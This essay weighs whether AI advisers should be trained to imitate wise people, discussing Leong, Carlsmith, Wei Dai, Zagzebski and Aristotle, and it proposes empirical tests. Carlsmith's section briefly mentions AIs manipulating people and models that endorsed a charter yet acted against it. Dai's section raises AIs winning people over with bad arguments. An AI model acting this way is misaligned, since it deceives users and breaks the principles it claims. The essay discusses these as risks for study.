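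Withholding letters for testing also leaves fewer for training. A developer can reduce this loss by dividing the archive into ten parts and training ten models, each on nine parts and tested on the tenth. The parts should be divided by topic or date, since a random division would put letters about the same patient in both the training and test sets. Dividing by date would also test whether a model trained on the physician's letters up to 1760 can predict what he changed his mind about by 1770. None of these tests can check a model's answer to the embryo question, because the archive has no letter about it.

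When scholars disagree about what a figure meant, Leong would train a separate model for each main school of thought. In Plato's early dialogues, for example, Socrates mostly questions people and claims to know very little, while Xenophon's Socrates readily gives practical advice about money and family. A single model trained on both would resemble neither writer's Socrates. Two models would at least show users where the answer depends on the source. But the models may give the same answer only because neither school has considered the question.

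Leong also suggests asking specialists to speculate about what a figure might have said on the questions that matter to the developer, to make errors on unfamiliar cases less likely. This fills the gap with the specialist's judgement, and Skinner would say that it attributes to the figure views he never expressed. A developer can test the specialists first. Before they write about embryos, they could read the physician's letters on other subjects and predict what he said about inoculation. If their predictions are wrong, their answers about gene editing shouldn't go into the training set under his name.

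There is some reason to doubt they would do well. Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed two literary scholars ten genuine Victorian passages and ten written by their model. The scholars judged the genuine passages to be machine-written 45% of the time. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought the phrase "brick-and-mortar" dated from the age of Amazon. With only two scholars, this is little more than an anecdote, and recognising a style is different from predicting an opinion, but both scholars knew the period well.

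Leong thinks imitation may be accurate enough only with living people who agree to take part. A laboratory can ask them the questions it cares about, look for cases where the model's predictions of their answers are uncertain, and have them reconsider views that seem to conflict. It can also ask them to write out steps they would normally skip as too basic.

The amount of work is manageable. Anthropic's 3 million tokens of advice are about 2.25 million words, and a person speaking at 150 words a minute could produce that many in 250 hours. Ericsson and Simon's findings suggest recording people as they think through a new problem, because asking them to explain their reasoning can change it. That change might be welcome when training an adviser if it makes the reasoning more careful, but the model would then be copying how people reason when asked to explain.

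Asking living people has its own problems. Some will refuse, and Leong worries that payment could push others towards the answers the laboratory wants, though he thinks this is less harmful than paying raters to apply a company's idea of a good answer. People's accounts of old decisions are also unreliable because, as Yakura and colleagues point out, later events shape how they remember and judge the past. It is therefore better to ask them about problems that are still open, but nobody yet knows how their answers will turn out. We have had more than two centuries to see how the physician's advice on inoculation turned out.

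## Philosophical arguments about whom to copy and whether people are good guides

Death records can show whether a physician was right about inoculation, but not whether an embryo counts as a patient. Many of the questions people would bring to a wise adviser, like the embryo question, can't be answered by checking results. For those questions, an AI laboratory needs some other reason to trust its choice of whom to copy.

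### Extending a concept to a new case

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), argues that AIs will have to handle such questions in the way people would. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Much of philosophy consists of working out how a concept applies to unusual cases. A philosopher proposes an analysis, compares it with intuitions about particular cases, and revises one or the other until they fit. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium.
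2. AIs that act on concepts such as honesty or harm will often have to apply them to cases nobody has faced before, and they can't always ask people what to do.
3. There may be no objectively correct way to extend these concepts. People may still care that AIs do it in the human way, even though that way is complicated, depends on accidents of human psychology, and is hard for anyone to describe.
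4. AIs therefore need the ability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and the disposition to do that kind rather than another.

On this account, the familiar uses of a concept are like training data, and philosophy is how people generalise from them. Carlsmith's example of a question with no clear answer is whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. Even two people with the same values might refine them differently and reach different verdicts, without either obviously making a mistake.

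He expects advanced AIs to acquire the ability eventually, because a system that understands people very well will know how they would extend a concept. He worries more about whether it will act on that knowledge. Some experiments have already found a small gap of this kind between knowing and acting, in models that endorsed a charter for assigning ships' crews but chose the lowest price instead.

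Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. An AI might predict people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser can. Brainwashing is obviously wrong, but it's much less clear when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative. The AI may be unable to ask people because the situation is too complex to explain or there is no time. Or it may foresee that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no, in which case choosing the wording already manipulates the answer.

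He also limits the claim, saying that an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to know that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Many borderline cases matter little, because whatever makes them borderline makes them less important. For someone who values life, for example, it may not matter much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. But the embryo question is no less important for being borderline, because a child may live with the result.

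If Carlsmith is right that the way humans extend concepts is partly accidental, that is a better argument for imitation than any Leong gives. A system might arrive at the same theorems without ever seeing a human proof, but it would have to learn a contingent human practice from people, because it could not arrive at one by reasoning alone. Carlsmith compares this learning to acculturation. He would train AIs on the best human examples, and he prefers those in which someone extends a principle to a live case, as the physician's letter on inoculation does, over the theoretical arguments in academic papers.

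But the standard in Carlsmith's argument is what people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from the conclusions recorded in an archive. The physician might have rejected half his letters after another year of thought. Carlsmith also leaves open whose philosophy an AI should follow, which he treats as the same problem as whose wishes it should serve. Someone who consults a copy of the physician gets the physician's way of extending the concept of a patient, and needs a reason to prefer it to their own.

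### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and his writing on AI safety, replied to Carlsmith that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because people disagree about it so much. They disagree even within a single tradition. If philosophers split evenly between five incompatible answers to a question, one picked at random as an exemplar would be right at most 20% of the time. Dai thinks developers must impose their own tradition on everyone else, have AIs reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, or perhaps find some compromise between the two. He finds none of these options acceptable.

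The arithmetic depends on each question having one right answer, which Carlsmith doubts, at least in ethics. If several ways of extending a concept are legitimate, disagreement doesn't prove that anyone is wrong. But this helps Carlsmith only a little, because a developer would still have to choose among the legitimate ways.

Dai also doubts that developers can train AIs to do philosophy well. His essay *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, written when image generators often gave people six fingers, compares the problem to drawing hands. In both cases, good training examples are scarce and poor ones are common. But bad philosophical arguments are much harder to recognize than badly drawn hands, and good new arguments take much longer to produce than photographs of hands. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as Dai expected, so the comparison is now useful mainly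 for these differences.

In the comments, a sceptic expected AIs to learn philosophy from the existing literature and from people's ratings of their answers. The sceptic also thought people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and wouldn't give it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai answered that AIs might become persuasive enough to win people over with bad arguments, and that some mistakes, such as a society permanently committing to its present values, can't be undone. The comparison with mathematics seems weak, since there are agreed ways to show that a proof fails.

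Another commenter suggested that either good philosophy exists but is hard to collect, or people can't tell good philosophy from bad, in which case nobody can collect it. Dai gives some credence to both possibilities. A laboratory that wants to copy wise people can work on the first problem by searching harder, but if the second possibility is true, it has no basis for choosing whom to copy.

His larger fear is that AIs will surpass people in most fields while remaining poor at philosophy, and that by then it will be too late to stop. He later noted that the AIs might avoid this outcome by realising that they are bad at philosophy and seeing why that matters. He expects them to lack this insight too, though he thinks it may be easier to teach than philosophy itself.

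Carlsmith and Dai could both learn from a test with living people. A group could work on an unfamiliar moral case for several weeks, recording their first reactions and their final judgements. Researchers would train a model on the group's earlier reasoning to see which of these it predicted. They would also show the group the model's arguments, with flawed ones planted among the good ones. If the model predicted the final judgements and the group spotted the flawed arguments, Dai would have less reason for doubt. If the model predicted only the first reactions, or the group accepted the flawed arguments as readily as the sound ones, Carlsmith's hope of training on human examples and ratings would look much weaker.

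### Choosing admired people before having a theory

People often recognise good judgement without being able to define it. Linda Zagzebski's *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (2010) builds a moral theory on this ability. She starts from a well-known account of words like "gold". People used the word successfully for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic structure, because they could point to a sample and mean whatever is the same element as that. Similarly, she suggests, a good person is a person "like that", where the speaker has in mind someone such as Confucius or Francis of Assisi. In her theory, we pick out such people by admiring them, and we learn what makes them good by studying their lives.

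She then defines other moral terms by reference to these people. A virtue is a trait we admire in an admirable person. The right act in a given situation is the one such a person would think has the best reasons in its favour. A duty is an act such a person would feel guilty for not doing.

Zagzebski's definition of a right act is close to what a user would ask of Leong's advisers. But she says that perhaps no exemplar has ever been in a given person's circumstances, and that being an exemplar may give someone reasons that ordinary people don't have. She compares a moral theory to a world map, which shows how places are related but doesn't guide people through a city. Her theory therefore supports choosing exemplars without a definition of goodness more than it supports relying on their verdicts in new cases.

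Researchers noticed early that the theory might suit machines. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) tried to formalize it. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) suggested machines could learn from records of morally excellent people, with each culture choosing its own exemplars, perhaps by vote. It also warned that the records of historical exemplars are probably too small and describe situations too different from ours.

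The comparison with gold omits a problem for training. Whether another lump is the same element as the sample depends on its atoms, whatever the person pointing at the sample believes. Nothing similar makes a model generalise from the trait that made the exemplar good. The model will generalise according to similarities it learned in pretraining, which might involve the physician's profession, his century or his prose. Zagzebski expects people to study their exemplars and find out which traits matter, but SFT has no such step.

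Kotsonis (2020), in *On the Limitations of Moral Exemplarism*, objects that admiration follows the values of the time. A student of the sophists, the teachers favoured by much of the Athenian ruling class, would have admired the strong and seen nothing admirable in a peasant's life. Most Germans under Nazi rule admired Hitler. Today, boys grow up admiring male athletes and businessmen, and girls female pop stars and models. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, adds that admiration still helps keep autocrats in power.

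Zagzebski grants that a whole community can be badly wrong about whom to admire. She trusts admiration only when it survives reflection and other people's criticism. According to Kotsonis, she hypothesizes that a conscientious Nazi would have compared Hitler with other people he admired and noticed that something was wrong. Kotsonis replies that few Germans managed this, and that those who did were presumably the ones who least needed an exemplar to learn from. The historical record supports him, but it doesn't show that careful reflection fails, since most people may never have tried it.

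Reflection can't uncover facts that someone has hidden, either. One of Zagzebski's later examples was Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. L'Arche Canada's *L’Arche releases independent report into the abusive practices of founder Jean Vanier* (2023) reports that, after his death, an independent commission validated the testimonies of 25 women against him. The commission found that Vanier belonged to a group that sexually exploited people who came for spiritual guidance. A laboratory that had trained an adviser on his books would have had to decide whether its advice on caring for others was still good, and it could not have determined this from the books, since their text had not changed.

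Researchers could test how much admiration depends on culture by asking people in several countries to choose exemplars from anonymous records of reasoning, with the writers' fame, sex and nationality hidden. The results would support Zagzebski if people from different cultures chose the same writers, and those writers had also judged better than others in cases whose outcomes are now known. They would support Kotsonis if the choices mainly reflected where the choosers grew up.

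### What to keep from Aristotle

Kotsonis points out that owning slaves did not stop people in Athens from admiring someone. Aristotle went further and defended slavery in the *Politics*, and he remains one of the most respected philosophers in history. Simplified, his argument is:

1. People who can't deliberate for themselves are better off under the direction of someone who can.
2. Some people lack this capacity by nature.
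3. It is therefore just, and good for them, that they are slaves.

He also reported the opposing view that slavery exists only by law and is unjust because it rests on force. He conceded that a prisoner of war might not be a slave by nature. Elsewhere in the same book, he recommended offering slaves their freedom as a reward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that slavery is good for them.

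If a developer training an adviser on Aristotle deleted only his conclusion about slavery, the remaining premises would still support similar conclusions about other groups. Kotsonis quotes another passage of the *Politics* in which Aristotle calls men superior by nature and makes them the rulers of women. A model could learn the pattern from that passage without ever reading about slavery.

The developer could instead keep the principle and correct the facts. People still accept a weak form of the principle when they appoint a guardian for a small child. But a guardian has to act for the child's good, while a master owns the slave and uses the slave's work for his own benefit. So slavery wouldn't follow even if some people couldn't deliberate.

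Aristotle's factual mistake also differed from the physician's ignorance of germs, because he needed no special instrument to see that the enslaved people around him planned and made decisions. He seems to have assumed that an established institution must have some natural basis, and to have given little weight to what the people subject to it would have said. These are faults of reasoning, so a developer can't remove them by correcting the facts. Reflective equilibrium doesn't reliably remove them either, because a slave owner who adjusts his principles and intuitions until they fit may only end up with a more consistent defence of slavery. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suspected that it would be a mistake to make this method part of the definition of human-like philosophy, and this example shows one reason why.

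Aristotle's habit of stating his opponents' case seems worth keeping, as does the idea that power over others needs a justification. His readiness to justify whatever already exists should go. But deciding what to keep relies on a standard that doesn't come from Aristotle. Croce notes that Zagzebski's "heroes" may be highly admirable for one trait but not for others, so Zagzebski wouldn't require people to copy everything about them. SFT, by contrast, gives equal weight to every token, including those in bad arguments. In *Imitating or Emulating?*, Engelen and Archer (2025) respond to critics who call teaching by example indoctrination because it expects pupils to resemble the exemplar, which is the whole objective of plain imitation learning.

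Developers could add articles explaining which parts of Aristotle to follow, but they would then need an account of what is admirable, which exemplarism had let them postpone. Zagzebski could answer that other exemplars, such as the opponents of slavery whom Aristotle mentions, supply the standard. That answer is reasonable, but it requires more than one exemplar and works only if the others don't share the fault. Laboratories choosing exemplars today can't easily see faults that nearly everyone shares. Carlsmith mentions that a person may think eating meat is fine and later decide that it's wrong.

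To test whether Aristotle's good habits can be separated from his bad ones, a developer could train a model on his works without the passages on slaves and women, then describe an invented society in which one group rules another. The developer would first tell the model that the ruled group can't deliberate, and then that it deliberates as well as its rulers. If the model then withdrew its support for the arrangement, that would be a reason to keep Aristotle's method and correct his premises. If it found a new justification for the arrangement, that would be a reason not to use him as an exemplar for such questions. Comparing the model with a copy trained on other Greek writers would help show whether its answer came from Aristotle or from the modern text in pretraining.

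### Separate advisers or a blend

The need for several exemplars again raises the question of whether to mix them. Leong gives two reasons for keeping them apart. The first is consistency, since principles from different people may clash. The second is commitment, since someone may do better to devote themselves fully to programming or fully to art than to divide their time and succeed at neither. He acknowledges the sceptical reply that even the wisest people are very inconsistent.

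Blending can produce contradictions even when every adviser is perfectly consistent. Suppose three advisers agree that doctors may edit an embryo's genes if the risk is small and the parents have the right to decide, and not otherwise, but disagree about whether these conditions hold:

| Adviser | Is the risk small? | May the parents decide? | May doctors do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Yes | Yes | Yes |
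| Judge | Yes | No | No |
| Priest | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the conclusion. A model that learned from all three advisers might give each answer as often as they do. If a user asked the three questions in separate conversations, so that the answers were independent, the model would break the advisers' shared rule 13 times out of 27 (48%). Within a single conversation, it could use its earlier answers to stay with one adviser. Models trained on stories with two types of character did something like this, because they learned which habits belonged to which type. They also mostly copied the friendlier type, so a model trained on all three advisers may in practice favour one without the user knowing which.

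The argument on the other side is that a single figure brings that figure's blind spots. But more advisers help only if their errors differ. For an average of numerical estimates that are all equally reliable, $n$ advisers are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten advisers are worth only 1.8 independent ones. On slavery, ten wealthy Athenians would probably have had highly correlated errors. Ten advisers fine-tuned from the same base model might too, even if the people they imitate lived centuries apart.

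Leong also expects poor choices of figure to have little effect, because he thinks many different wise people would recommend similar things if their main job as advisers were to help build a later and wiser AI. This doesn't fit well with his worry about mixing. Blending wise people would do much harm only if they often disagreed, and then it would matter a great deal whom the laboratory picked. They might agree about how to train an AI while disagreeing about how to live, which would reconcile the two claims, but Leong gives no evidence that they do.

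A user who consults five separate advisers and gets five answers has to choose one, and may well choose the one they already agreed with. Separate advisers are still better than a blend that hides the disagreement, particularly if Dai is right that nobody is entitled to choose one tradition for everyone.

An experiment could compare separate models, each trained on one person's texts, with a blended model trained on all the texts and another trained on all the texts labeled with their authors' names. Researchers would ask each model sets of linked questions, count its contradictions, and compare them with how often the people contradicted themselves. If the blended model contradicted itself no more often than the people did, Leong's worry about consistency would be much weaker. The case for having several advisers would weaken if the separate models all made the same mistakes.

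### Whether AI could work out the answers itself

All of this assumes that AIs need people as guides. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic about AIs finding the answers themselves in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The post estimates a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, create AIs able to settle important ethical questions correctly. It adds that AIs would probably get closer to the right answers than people, even if they didn't reach them.

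One argument is that people already know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe is not five minutes old. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but they acquired some philosophical ability anyway, and developers could aim for that ability directly. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so it could advance quickly once AIs were able to do it. The main weakness, which Bentham's Bulldog admits, is that careful reasoning might only make beliefs more consistent and leave a system with bad starting points in error, as Aristotle's case illustrates.

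The essay also describes two plans. In one, the "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The resulting AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. People can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and the ladder relies on this. Leong's plan needs laboratories to be able to do the same with wisdom. But errors could build up in the ladder. If each round had a 5% chance of rewarding a clever mistake that later rounds built on, the chance of getting through 20 rounds without such a mistake would be $0.95^{20}$, or 36%.

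In Forethought's notes on a podcast discussion, the host, Fin Moorhouse, has similar doubts about whether AIs grading ever better AIs would work well enough. The notes also mention the risk that people will select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them and lock in something mediocre. In Aristotle's Athens, for example, a grader with ordinary opinions might have marked down the argument that slavery is unjust.

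Carl Shulman, who writes about advanced AI, proposed the other plan. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test which approach works best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where they can check the results, and then trust that approach on philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, and would most trust answers that very different methods agree on.

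A laboratory could choose human exemplars in the same way, by their record on questions with known answers, which would rely less on fame. But Aristotle would have done very well on such a test. He described how the young of one kind of dogfish grow attached to the mother's womb, which zoologists confirmed only in the nineteenth century. His case shows that someone can judge facts very well and still judge people terribly, though one example doesn't refute the plan.

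Better historical language models could provide more evidence. Researchers could train several on text from before a major moral change, such as the abolition of slavery, each with a different approach to reasoning, and rank them by how well they anticipated later scientific findings. If the best ones also came closest to the moral views that people later adopted, Shulman's plan would look more promising. If scientific foresight turned out to be unrelated to moral foresight, it would give us little reason to trust a model on ethics. Even a positive result would call for caution because, as Carlsmith points out, a moral consensus can be wrong.

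### The case against wise AIs

*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, another prize-winning entry in the competition that Leong entered, argues that developers shouldn't yet try to make AIs wise. It defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics by intuition. An intuition is easy to state but hard to justify, so other people have to take it on trust. The essay compares wisdom in this sense to one part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. That part proposes promising moves almost immediately but can't explain them, while another part searches through possible continuations.

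The essay argues that people will have good reason to distrust early advanced AIs, so they should be able to check how the AIs reach their conclusions. It therefore favors a "Peter Singer AI", named after the moral philosopher, over a "Dalai Lama AI". The Singer AI would start from widely shared moral intuitions and work out what follows in visible steps, while the Dalai Lama AI might have excellent insights that would be hard to verify. People would supply the wisdom themselves until they had good evidence that the AIs were trustworthy.

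Much of this objection depends on how wisdom is defined. If wisdom includes careful reasoning, a laboratory can choose exemplars who explain themselves. The physician's letter on inoculation, for example, gives reasons that a reader can examine. The objection is stronger against Leong's hope that a model will learn from its exemplar to sense when a case is unfamiliar, because that sense may be an intuition that nobody can check.

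Reasoning in visible steps still requires good intuitions. An adviser in Athens that began with widely shared intuitions might have argued carefully and openly for slavery. On gene editing, people have few shared intuitions to start from. The visible steps also may not be what produced the answer. According to the essay, people often make up reasons for an intuition afterwards, and a model trained on their explanations could learn to do the same.

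Researchers can measure whether visible reasoning protects users. They could give participants advice on cases whose outcomes are known, but not to the participants, make some of the advice deliberately wrong, and show the reasoning to only half of the group. If the people who saw the reasoning caught many more of the errors, Leong would have to favour exemplars who reason openly over those with the best instincts. If they caught no more errors than the others, or if a good argument made them more likely to accept bad advice, there would be little reason to choose an adviser that only shows its steps over a wise one.
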